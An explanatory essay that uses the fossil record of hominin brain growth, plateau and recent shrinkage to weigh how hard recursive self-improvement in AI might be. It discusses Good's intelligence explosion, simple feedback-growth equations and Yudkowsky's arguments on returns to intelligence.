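# What the limits on human brain size suggest about the difficulty of recursive self-improvement in AI

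## What do brain enlargement and self-improving AI have in common?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. If each round strengthened the next, AI capability could rise very fast. Nobody has yet observed RSI over many generations, so people who want to know how hard it will be look for evidence in similar processes, such as the evolution of the human brain. The brains of hominins (modern humans and their extinct relatives since the split from the chimpanzee line) roughly tripled in size over about three million years, then stopped growing.

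Brain enlargement and AI self-improvement both happen in many steps, each building on the one before. In both, greater intelligence involves tradeoffs, and each step may be harder than the last. But natural selection enlarged the brain, whereas a self-improving AI would make its own improvements, which limits how much we can learn about AI from the brain's history.

### Brains and natural selection

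A brain is a network of nerve cells, or neurons. Each neuron collects signals from other neurons and, when these add up to enough, sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre called an axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions through which the pulse affects the next cells. Grey matter holds most of the cell bodies and synapses. White matter consists of the long axons that connect distant regions, and it looks pale because many of them have a fatty sheath. A bigger brain therefore needs more neurons and more fibres to connect them, and both take up space and use energy.

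Natural selection makes heritable variants more common when the individuals carrying them leave more descendants than others do. Biologists call an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations its fitness. Even a small difference in fitness can make a variant much more common. If carriers of a mutation leave one per cent more surviving offspring than everyone else, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows about 2.7-fold in a hundred generations, which for humans is two or three thousand years.

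Natural selection does not act on future benefits. Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, and one spreads if it immediately increases fitness in the body and surroundings where it appears. Fitness is not the same as intelligence, so a mutation that makes an animal cleverer but hungrier will spread only if the cleverness adds more descendants than the hunger prevents. A biology textbook from Macmillan applies this reasoning in reverse: a large brain takes a lot of resources to build and maintain, so it must have done something useful enough for selection to favour it.

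### From Good's argument to present usage

The classic argument about self-improving machines comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, but did not try to guess on what principles.

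Part of the idea dates to the late 1940s, when John von Neumann, one of the founders of computer science, was working on machines that build other machines. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, he held that a machine below a critical degree of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself, while above that threshold each machine can build a more complex one.

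The term RSI plausibly originated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which adds that writers have used it inconsistently since. They disagree mostly about how much of the work AI must do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) reserves the term for full automation, with no human intervention. *When AI builds itself*, by staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise uses it for a system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor, and says no such system exists yet. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.

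Ord's broad definition of recursive self-improvement is better suited to a comparison with evolution because it does not assume the answer. It also fits current practice, in which AI agents write code and run experiments while, according to the AI Security Institute, people still set the research priorities.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. One answer, from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), is that it can be a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. Even in this broad sense, the improvements from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next.

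That proviso excludes much of what looks like self-improvement. Suppose an AI agent makes model-training code run ten per cent faster. The product is better, but if the same agent then goes on to the next problem, the research process has not changed, and the next problem may well be harder. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reserves the term RSI for cases where the research process is applied to itself. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, likewise holds that repeated optimisation alone does not make a process recursive.

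### What "difficulty" means

AI companies improve their systems several times a year. The difficult part of recursive self-improvement is making each round of improvement lead to another that is large and quick enough for progress to keep its pace or speed up. Good's argument omits this step. Suppose the first AI-designed system is 10 points better than its maker on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They argue that it may not if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop has to wait for something it cannot speed up.

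The size of a multiplication factor does not by itself determine how fast growth happens. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile led, on average, to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, and any figure above 1 means growth. The neutron level doubled only every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor, and Fermi would have had no time to react.

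*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this kind of threshold to AI. Gains amplify from one development cycle to the next when a "reproduction number" exceeds 1, which happens when research capability grows faster than the remaining research problems get harder. The threshold isn't a fixed level of intelligence, so a brilliant system could fall short of it even if a fairly weak one had passed it in a field full of easy problems.

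The simplest way to put the feedback into mathematics, which Ord takes as his starting point, is one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r, which economists would call an elasticity, is the strength of the feedback. When A rises by one per cent, the speed of improvement rises by about r per cent. To see the effect of r, suppose the first doubling of capability takes one year.

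If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. With r = 0.5, a system twice as capable improves only about 1.4 times as fast, but its next doubling requires twice as much improvement. So if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third 2 and the fourth 2.8. Capability still grows without limit, but by a smaller percentage each year.

If r equals 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and every doubling takes one year. This is exponential growth, like compound interest.

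If r is above 1, the doublings speed up. With r = 2, a system twice as capable improves four times as fast, so the second doubling takes six months, the third three months and the fourth about six weeks. Any number of doublings fits within two years, and at the two-year mark the equation gives infinite capability. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Some limit that the equation leaves out would slow growth before then and bend the curve into an S, though perhaps only after an enormous rise.

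Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the case where capability goes to infinity in finite time. A looser meaning, more useful in a finite world, is any very rapid rise in AI capability driven by RSI. They call progress "self-sustaining acceleration" when it keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as human labour or computing power. In the simple equation, this happens when r is above 1. Their rough calculation from September 2026 put AI below that threshold but moving towards it.

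When r is close to 1, the cases are hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling takes 1.07 years with r = 0.9 and 0.93 years with r = 1.1, a difference that few measurements of AI progress could detect. The tenth doubling takes about 1.9 years with r = 0.9 and a little over six months with r = 1.1. Growth with r = 1.1 reaches a vertical asymptote after about fifteen years, while growth with r = 0.9 never does. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *From AGI to ASI* that some forces speed research up while others slow it down, and that early on it is hard to measure which are growing faster. This difficulty is one reason to look for evidence outside AI.

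### Two readings of the brain's history

Selection enlarged hominin brains for a very long time and then stopped. On one reading, this means that further intelligence must have been hard to get, or that its benefits did not outweigh its drawbacks. The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, thinks it "very likely that there is a law of diminishing returns" to adding brain cells indefinitely. Jeffrey Stibel's study of fossil brains, which Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reported in *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs and survival*, attributes the slowdown to energy and climate. Someone who applies this reading to AI will expect r to be below 1, or to fall below it soon.

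On the other reading, engineers ought to do better than evolution because they can plan and test their designs. Evolution has no foresight and works through random mutations, yet it tripled the brain's size without visibly slowing down along the way. Yudkowsky makes this argument and expects large returns from minds that redesign themselves.

The two camps draw on different periods of the same fossil record, so fossils alone are unlikely to settle their argument. Both also have to justify applying evidence about a brain shaped by selection to a machine that helps design itself.

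### Improvement from outside and from inside

The comparison breaks down mainly because in recursive self-improvement the improved system does the improving, whereas evolution changed brains from outside. A hominin with a slightly better brain could not use it to design its children's brains, and its intelligence did not make useful mutations more common or give selection any foresight. Yudkowsky allows that selection for intelligence probably strengthened over hominin history, so brains may have had some influence on the process that shaped them, but they did not direct it.

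Ord starts from a standard economic model of research, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and on how far the field has already come. Later ideas are harder to find, an effect represented by a number β (beta), which is above zero. Researchers also duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the output. A second number, λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers contribute. With a fixed human workforce, the exponent r in the growth equation is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so growth slows.

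If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, every gain in efficiency lets the same machines run more AI researchers, and the exponent r becomes 1 − β + λ. To illustrate, if β = 0.5, r is 0.5 with human researchers. With AI researchers and λ = 0.7, r is 1.2, so a field that was slowing down starts to accelerate, although its problems are just as hard as before. With λ = 0.3, r is only 0.8 and progress still slows. In this model, handing the research to AI always helps, but progress accelerates only when λ is larger than β. Ord points out that the model includes growth in the quantity of AI labour but not in its intelligence, so it may understate the effect.

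Natural selection resembles the case of the fixed workforce because the process improving brains was external to them and did not become more powerful as they improved. A slowdown in brain growth is therefore weak evidence that AI improving itself would slow down too. This difference does not make recursive self-improvement easy, however, because the drawbacks of larger brains might have counterparts in AI, and a self-improving system would still face them.

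Four constraints on brain size may have counterparts in AI. The most obvious is energy. The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of body weight but, by Scientific American's figures, uses 20 per cent of the calories a person burns at rest, and AI systems need large amounts of electricity. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain unless its fibres carry them faster, and large computers are similarly delayed when data moves between chips. A big-headed baby is hard to deliver and takes years to raise, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the time and computing power that one generation of systems needs to produce the next. Some researchers suspect that the genetic changes behind the human brain also made people more prone to psychiatric disorders such as schizophrenia, which raises the possibility that AI systems, too, become less stable as they become more capable.

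## When did human brains stop growing, and was there a physical ceiling?

Any of these constraints could explain why human brains stopped growing, but it matters whether growth really stopped and when. A halt 300,000 years ago would need a different explanation from one that came with farming.

### The fossil sequence

Brains do not fossilise, so researchers measure cranial capacity, the volume inside the skull, of which the brain fills a little over 90 per cent. The oldest known hominin, *Sahelanthropus tchadensis*, lived about 7 million years ago and had a brain of around 360 cubic centimetres (cc), according to Barras (2024). Brains grew very slowly for the next 5 million years. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, which re-examined 193 fossils, found capacities below or slightly above 500 cc until about 2 million years ago, not much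 larger than those of living great apes. Most of the growth came after that, in the genus *Homo*.

The averages below come from *The Evolution of Brain and Body Size in Genus Homo* (2026).

| Species | Average date (years ago) | Mean cranial capacity (cc) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.2 million | 457 | 4 |
| *Australopithecus africanus* | 2.5 million | 465 | 7 |
| *Homo habilis* | 1.8 million | 609 | 6 |
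| *Homo erectus* | 960,000 | 949 | 29 |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 390,000 | 417 | 1 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 290,000 | 1,282 | 9 |
| *Homo naledi* | 270,000 | 545 | 3 |
| Neanderthals | 80,000 | 1,410 | 21 |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils) | 40,000 | 1,469 | 71 |

Bodies grew too, and larger animals tend to have larger brains. Mahon (2024) notes in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* that brain growth closely followed body weight at first and became more independent of it over the last 500,000 years.

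Two species in the table break the upward trend. *Homo floresiensis* was about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, where most of its remains date from about 200,000 to 60,000 years ago. Its brain was no bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet archaeologists have found stone tools and signs of butchery alongside its bones. *Homo naledi* lived in South Africa at about the time *Homo sapiens* was emerging.

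Both species had small bodies, which explains much of the difference. Across *Homo*, a species with a one per cent heavier body has a brain about 1.27 per cent larger, compared with 0.8 per cent across other living primates. The fitted line for *Homo* predicts about 440 cc for *floresiensis*, close to the 417 cc of its only measured skull. For *naledi* it predicts nearly 700 cc, so its brain was about a fifth smaller than expected, though fossil *Homo sapiens* lies about as far above the line. Both species survived into the last few hundred thousand years, so hominins evidently didn't need large brains to last that long.

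### Growth within species

Average hominin brain size could rise because brains grew within each species or because large-brained species replaced small-brained ones. If replacement accounted for the whole increase, the average would have stopped rising when *Homo sapiens* became the only hominin left, and we could infer nothing from the halt about the drawbacks of a larger brain.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 fossil skulls to separate changes within species from differences between species. They split each skull's date into the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average. They then estimated how each part related to cranial capacity, allowing for body mass and the family relationships between species. Because experts disagree about many dates, species labels and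 ancestries, they repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data. Within a species, later skulls tended to hold larger brains. After allowing for body mass, the average date of the species was not significantly related to cranial capacity. The trend within species was steeper in more recent species and steepest in Neanderthals.

The finding that body mass had little effect within species is less secure than the finding about time, because the researchers had no body mass estimate for 184 of the 285 skulls. For each of these, they drew a value at random from the known range for the species, sometimes narrowed by period and region. An earlier study by Du and colleagues, of 94 fossils from 13 species, also supports growth within species as the main process. Lab Manager's *Brain Size of Human Ancestors Evolved Gradually Over 3 Million Years* reports that they gave a smaller role to the arrival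 of large-brained species and the extinction of small-brained ones.

Brain growth within a species doesn't necessarily mean that selection steadily favoured larger brains. Mark Hubbe and Katerina Harvati compared measurements of 87 *Homo* skulls with six models of evolution. According to the University of Tübingen's *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), random change and long periods of stasis explained the differences much better than sustained directional selection. Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew most when something temporarily loosened the constraints on them, above all cultural innovations that gave people access to more food.

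This is hard to reconcile with the accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues found, although both teams reject the idea that a single constant pressure acted on every hominin species. If Hubbe and Harvati are right, long pauses were a normal part of brain evolution. An older account in Scientific American's *Rambling Road to Humanity* describes brain size as fairly constant from 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago, followed by a sharp rise. Researchers have long disputed that pause, but if it happened, it lasted longer than the present one.

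### When growth slowed

The best-known estimate of when growth slowed comes from Jeffrey Stibel's 2025 study in *Brain & Cognition*. According to Kara-Yakoubian, he analysed about 800 adult skulls from across the genus *Homo* and estimated brain sizes from their capacities, using a regression formula validated across 27 primate species. He grouped the fossils into 100,000-year intervals. Brains grew significantly until about 300,000 years ago, then more slowly until they peaked about 100,000 years ago. Stibel interprets the later pattern as stabilising selection, in which individuals with near-average brain sizes leave the most descendants.

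Of the 789 skulls, 690 were from modern humans and only 99 were not. *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old, so the study's evidence on earlier growth comes from those 99 skulls at most, and some of them belong to Neanderthals who lived later. Spread evenly over two million years, 99 skulls would be about five per 100,000 years. The general rise in brain size is large enough to show even in such a small sample, but one or two new skulls could shift the date at which it slowed.

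The date of the peak is also approximate, since it is based on intervals of 100,000 years. The table's 71 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls have an average age of about 40,000 years and are as large as those of any earlier group. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,499 cc for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, roughly 50,000 to 12,000 years ago. Brains therefore stayed near their maximum size long after Stibel's peak.

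Other evidence puts the end of growth in our own species much earlier. Science News' *Human brains rounded into shape over 200,000 years or more* reports that the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, already had brains of about the present size. But Püschel and colleagues report that brains grew within *Homo sapiens* as well as in Neanderthals. They adjusted for body mass and used a different set of skulls, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that it does. Growth may not have stopped at a single date, since Neanderthal brains seem to have kept growing after ours had levelled off.

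Stibel also found that brains were larger in cold glacial periods than in warmer interglacial ones, but the difference was significant only within the last 100,000 years. Stibel attributes this to the heat that brains produce, which makes a large one a greater burden in a warm climate. For earlier hominins, *Thermal constraints on Middle Pleistocene hominin brain evolution and cognition* connects a marked rise in cranial capacity after 400,000 years ago with the spread of hearths at high latitudes, where fire provided warmth as well as a means of cooking. Cold may have held brains back before people controlled fire and favoured larger ones later, but a relationship that changes direction is weak support for a general law about climate and brain size.

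Stibel also suggests that large brains may have put some early humans at risk of extinction, but there is contrary evidence from other mammals. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* found that, for a given body size, species with larger brains were more likely to survive the wave of extinctions around the end of the last ice age.

### Have brains shrunk since?

In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues reported that human brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago. They used change-point analysis, which fits a series of straight lines to data and estimates when the slope changes. Their data came from 987 skulls, the oldest from an ape that lived almost ten million years ago.

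Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected that the sample could not support such a precise date. It included 578 skulls from the final hundred years but only 23 from the crucial period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski kept only the *Homo sapiens* skulls, averaged those from each century, and ran the analysis again. They found no change near 3,000 years ago and no trend over the whole 300,000 years.

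DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that averaging by century gives a single odd skull from a thinly sampled century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. They removed a large collection of doubtful skulls, added others from the missing period and compared the averages directly. *Homo sapiens* skulls more than 11,700 years old averaged 1,458 cc, against about 1,304 cc for recent ones. The difference was still significant when they replaced the recent skulls with a separate worldwide collection of 5,288, which averaged 1,349 cc. They put the overall reduction at 100 to 150 cc.

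The reply gives good evidence that brains shrank, but weaker evidence for when. DeSilva and colleagues show that skulls from the last 3,000 years are smaller on average than older ones, which would also be true if the decline had begun 10,000 years ago. A separate study of 14,000 skulls, by Maciej Henneberg, places most of the loss in the last 3,000 years. But *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans*, an earlier paper by Stibel, dates the start to roughly 15,000 years ago. Stibel also co-wrote the 2023 reply, so his work and DeSilva's are not fully independent.

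Bodies became smaller over the same period, which must explain part of the change, but *Shrunken Social Brains* describes the reduction as larger than smaller bodies alone would produce. Poorer childhood nutrition among early farmers may also have contributed without any genetic change, so smaller skulls alone do not prove that selection began to favour smaller brains.

### Did culture take over from brain growth?

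Stibel attributes the plateau to "cognitive offloading", in which people moved mental work into tools, language and shared culture, so they could keep improving their thinking without larger brains. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that brains later shrank because people in complex societies could specialise and rely on what others knew, which reduced the benefit of a large brain that uses a lot of energy. They compare this with ants, whose brains have grown in some species and shrunk in others as their societies became more complex.

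The two versions apply to different periods. Farming and cities came too late to explain why growth slowed 300,000 or even 100,000 years ago, so Stibel's version depends on older tools and on language, which leaves no direct trace in fossils. DeSilva's version is easier to test. Villmoare and Grabowski point out that complex societies arose at different times in different places, so if DeSilva's version is right, brains should have shrunk at different times too. The 2021 sample pooled skulls from around the world, so it could not show whether they did.

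DeSilva and colleagues also report that the brains of cattle, pigs, horses and other animals that live with people have shrunk in the last 10,000 years. People feed and protect these animals, which suggests that an easier life could reduce the benefit of a large brain even without a way to store knowledge outside it.

A rival hypothesis in Live Science, which does not rely on offloading, is that early humans specialised in hunting elephants and other very large animals. As these became scarce, selection would have favoured larger brains for catching smaller, faster prey, and farming would later have removed that need.

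Culture may also have helped brains grow. Hubbe and Harvati think it did, by providing the food to support larger brains and more uses for intelligence. Püschel and colleagues consider their accelerating trend consistent with positive feedback between brain size and social life, technology or language. The same inventions could have encouraged larger brains at one stage and reduced the need for them at another, but the fossils do not show when one effect overtook the other. So far, cognitive offloading is little more than a reasonable hypothesis about why growth stopped.

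### Was there a physical ceiling?

Mammals can have much larger brains than ours. Mahon gives an average of 1,350 to 1,400 grams for living people, up to 6,000 grams for elphants and up to 9,200 grams for sperm whales. These animals show that such a large brain can develop and work. But they have enormous bodies to feed and carry their brains, so they don't show that a hominin could have supported one.

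Neanderthals are a closer comparison. Their average brain volume depends on which skulls are included, ranging from about 1,410 cc in the table to 1,567 cc for the ten "Classic" and late eastern specimens in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Even the lower figure exceeds the present human average. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* notes that their brains also differed from ours in shape, and that it is unclear what this meant for their thinking. Neanderthals were heavier than *Homo sapiens*, which probably explains some of the extra volume. Still, they walked upright and gave birth to large-headed babies, as we do, and they lived with these brains for many thousands of years.

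Living people provide the most direct evidence. Mahon gives a range of about 1,100 to 1,800 grams for human brains, so some people have brains nearly a third heavier than average. They could not exist if a physical limit had stopped growth at the average.

Human brain size may have a physical ceiling, which Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts at about 3,500 cc, two to three times the present size. As primate brains get larger, the white matter that connects distant regions grows faster than the grey matter. White matter makes up about a third of a human brain, and Hofman's equations predict about half for a primate with a 3,000 cc brain. Hofman calculates that growth beyond 3,500 cc would make the brain less efficient. This figure is very uncertain because it extends a trend among living primates to more than twice the size of the human brain, the largest among them. But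 the true ceiling would have to be far lower than Hofman's estimate to explain why human brains stopped growing near 1,450 cc. Hofman nevertheless concludes that humans have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling so far above our present brain size.

### A balance that could move

The halt looks most like a balance between the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain. If each additional cubic centimetre brought a smaller benefit than the last, while its disadvantages stayed the same or grew, selection would enlarge the brain until the two were equal and then keep it at that size. Individuals would still vary around the average, as they do, and the average would move if food, climate or ways of life changed. If a physical limit had stopped the growth, many people's brains should instead be just below that limit in size, and almost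 none above it.

The speed of the recent shrinkage, if it is real, also suggests that human populations probably had enough genetic variation for brains to keep growing, if people with larger brains had continued to have more descendants. Brains grew from 450 to 1,450 cc over three million years, or little more than 3 cc every 10,000 years. A loss of 100 to 150 cc in about 10,000 years is at least thirty times as fast. Short-term changes always look faster than long-term averages, in which rises and falls cancel out, and some of the loss may not be genetic. But Du and colleagues also found that brain size evolved much more slowly within hominin lineages than it does today.

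The most likely explanation for why brain size changed little over most of the last 300,000 years is that the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain roughly balanced. In the last 10,000 years or so, farming, a warmer climate or dependence on other people may have shifted that balance towards smaller brains. The brain kept evolving long after it reached its present size. The rounded shape typical of people today appeared only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

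## What can a halt in brain growth tell us about the returns to intelligence?

If brains stopped growing because the advantages and disadvantages of a larger brain came into balance, extra intelligence may have become less useful, or it may have stayed just as useful while the drawbacks of a larger brain grew. The difference matters for AI because its designers may be able to avoid some of those drawbacks.

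### One halt, two explanations

When brain growth stops, the extra benefit of a slightly larger brain equals the extra harm, measured in descendants. The halt does not show whether the benefit fell or the harm rose.

Brains of size s evolve in two imaginary worlds. In world A, the benefit of a brain is the natural logarithm of s, so each doubling in size adds about 0.69 units of benefit, while the drawbacks are proportional to size. In world B, each added unit of brain is as useful as the last but has greater drawbacks.

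| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of a brain of size s | ln s | s |
| Cost | s | s²/2 |
| Marginal benefit | 1/s | 1 |
| Marginal cost | 1 | s |
| Size at which growth stops | 1 | 1 |
| Size if costs fall to a tenth | 10 | 10 |
| Resulting rise in benefit | 2.3 | 9 |

Brains stop growing at the same size in both worlds, and when costs fall to a tenth, they grow to the same new size. But this growth adds 2.3 units of benefit in world A and 9 in world B. Doubling brain size from 10 to 20 would add 0.7 units in A and 10 in B. An engineer who didn't face the biological costs would therefore gain little from larger brains in world A but a great deal in world B.

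Skulls alone can't show which of the two worlds they came from. In both, if costs fall to a fraction c of their old level, brains stop growing at 1/c times their old size, so even a perfect record of brains growing as food became easier to get would fit either. Telling the worlds apart requires measuring the costs directly. If each extra cubic centimetre costs about as much as the last, the benefit of each one must have been shrinking when growth stopped. If the costs climb steeply, that benefit need not have shrunk at all.

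### Brain size, intelligence and descendants

In both worlds, the benefit of a larger brain is extra descendants, which are not a goal of AI developers. Yudkowsky therefore splits the benefit into two steps. A larger brain may make an animal more intelligent (the cognitive return on brain size), and greater intelligence may bring it more descendants (the fitness return on cognition). Selection responds to the product of the two returns, so brain growth can stop even if only one of them has fallen sharply.

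In an example adapted from Yudkowsky, each increase in brain size makes a hunter better at predicting what deer will do. Once he can outwit any deer he meets, further improvement brings no more meat, so his descendants' brains stop growing even though larger ones would still be cleverer. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had one child, which shows that such intelligence doesn't guarantee many descendants.

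Brain growth can also overstate the returns to intelligence. If people prefer the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals may have many more children. Brains would then grow quickly even though each step added little ability. Yudkowsky accepts that, to whatever extent this happened, the returns implied by brain growth would not fully carry over to a machine working on a scientific problem, where being slightly better earns no outsized reward.

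Living people provide some evidence about the cognitive return alone. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and measured intelligence at about 0.3, so differences in size account for roughly 9 per cent of the variation in test scores. Childhood nutrition may affect both size and scores, so the causal share could be smaller. Von Neumann's scientific output was far more than twice that of an average person, though his brain was evidently not twice the normal size. Large differences in ability can therefore arise from something other than size, so intelligence could have kept evolving after brains stopped growing.

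### Why brain growth might imply strong returns

Yudkowsky begins his argument with energy, which the body can use in any organ. If a little more energy in the immune system led to more descendants than the same amount in the brain, selection would favour bodies that shifted energy from the brain to the immune system. Over time, the marginal return on energy should become about equal in every organ.

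Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it does the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If more thinking would bring little extra benefit, selection should favour a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concludes that better wiring must have raised the return on additional brain tissue. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that their total spending rises.

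Efficiency does not always have this effect, because one part of a system can hold back the rest. In another of his examples, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. If buns took no work, the 9 units saved would not be enough for a tenth meal, because the tenth hot dog takes 10. A brain with one region that scales badly could be limited in the same way.

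The two imaginary worlds show how much the Jevons argument can establish. Suppose better wiring makes every unit of brain twice as effective. In world A, the benefit becomes ln(2s), which is a constant plus ln(s), so the marginal benefit is still 1/s and the brain stays the same size. In world B, the marginal benefit doubles and so does the size of the brain. If better wiring made hominin brains grow, returns cannot have diminished as steeply as in world A. But better access to food enlarges brains in both worlds, and Hubbe and Harvati think it allowed the largest increases.

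Yudkowsky argues that wiring mattered because selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human one, the change should have taken far less time than it did. The recent shrinkage of human brains, if it is real and genetic, supports his premise that size can change quickly. But a slow improvement in food supply could have held back brain growth just as well as slow progress in wiring, and skulls preserve little evidence about either.

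He draws a firmer conclusion about hardware. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', so the step to human intelligence did not require exponentially more tissue. This counts against any general law that each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the hardware.

### Did progress become harder?

Yudkowsky's other main argument is that if each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He thinks the tools, campfires and brain sizes in the record show a steady or slightly accelerating rise.

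A later statistical study, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, supports him on brain size. It measured how far each hominin's brain exceeded the size that data from other species would predict for its body, then compared several models of how that excess had changed, using a score that penalises unnecessary complexity. The best model had an accelerating trend towards larger brains. It scored clearly better than a model with a constant-speed trend, but only slightly better than one with acceleration and no preferred direction. Like Püschel and colleagues' result, this is evidence about size and provides little evidence about how much each increase added to intelligence.

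The pace of evolutionary progress can also be a misleading guide to returns, because selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Once hominins competed mainly through tools, planning and alliances, a better brain would have affected survival more than before. Progress could then have stayed steady even as returns fell steeply, just as a company can keep improving its product at the same rate by hiring ever more engineers.

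Yudkowsky argues from population genetics that stronger selection could not have masked a collapse in the returns to intelligence. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of 500,000 it takes about 875 generations to do so. With an advantage of 0.3 per cent, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years. If mutations for intelligence had come to offer so small an advantage, most would have disappeared and brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

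This sets a lower limit on the fitness return from each successful mutation. It also sets a lower limit on the cognitive return, but only if small gains in intelligence did not lead to disproportionately large gains in descendants, as they could have through mate choice. Both limits apply only to the period of growth, since brain growth eventually stopped.

He also argues that if returns to intelligence had been falling steeply, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, whereas only one species on Earth has human-level intelligence. That has been the case only recently, since Neanderthals, with brains as large as ours, were alive within the last 100,000 years. Competition from *Homo sapiens* could have eliminated a close rival as easily as a distant one.

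Yudkowsky concedes that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in very recent evolution. He infers this from Neanderthals and some living people, who show that larger heads were possible. In a footnote he adds that the fitness return on cognition may have levelled off so sharply that better wiring now makes brains smaller, as in the case of the light bulbs. If so, the benefit of either more thinking or more brain tissue would have fallen well below its earlier level, though people would not necessarily have become less intelligent.

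### From steady returns to self-improvement

Yudkowsky then moves from evolution to AI by "folding in" the curve, which means imagining that a self-improving mind faces the same problems that natural selection faced. He expects such a mind either to get stuck early, because it is too weak to make useful changes, or to start improving very rapidly.

This depends on the shape of the curve, as a short calculation shows. Suppose intelligence is proportional to the total effort so far, raised to a power p. Returns are steady if p is 1 and diminish if p is below 1. If a self-improving system's effort per year is also proportional to its intelligence, then Ord's exponent r, the strength of the feedback, is 2 − 1/p.

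Steady returns therefore give r = 1, which means exponential growth. If p is 1.1, r is about 1.09 and growth is faster than exponential, while if p is 0.9, r is about 0.89 and growth is slower than exponential. The fossil record is much too coarse to tell whether p is 0.9 or 1.1. Yudkowsky says that the slight acceleration in brain size could come from steady returns and strengthening selection, which would put p at 1. On that reading, brain evolution makes exponential growth plausible for a self-improving AI but gives no particular reason to expect an explosion.

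The brain's history also provides no evidence for the assumption that effort rises in proportion to intelligence, because brains were not designed by earlier brains. Measurements of AI research are better evidence on this question.

### Was culture a one-time gain?

People have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but it took many people to do it. There are far more people than chimpanzees, and people pass on what they learn through speech and writing. The more of the gap in achievement these advantages explain, the less of it is due to larger brains or better wiring. If accumulating knowledge is a threshold that humans have already crossed, a machine more intelligent than a person might have a much smaller advantage over us than we have over chimpanzees.

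Yudkowsky, who raises this objection himself, replies that humans may be only just over the threshold. People cannot copy a skill from one head to another, whereas AI systems could make thousands of copies of their best performer and share what each one learns. But he also describes how this advantage could be smaller than it seems. A thousand individuals who share 1 per cent of their knowledge might outperform a hundred million who share none. A thousand who share everything would not necessarily outperform a hundred million who share 1 per cent, because most of the gain may come from sharing anything at all.

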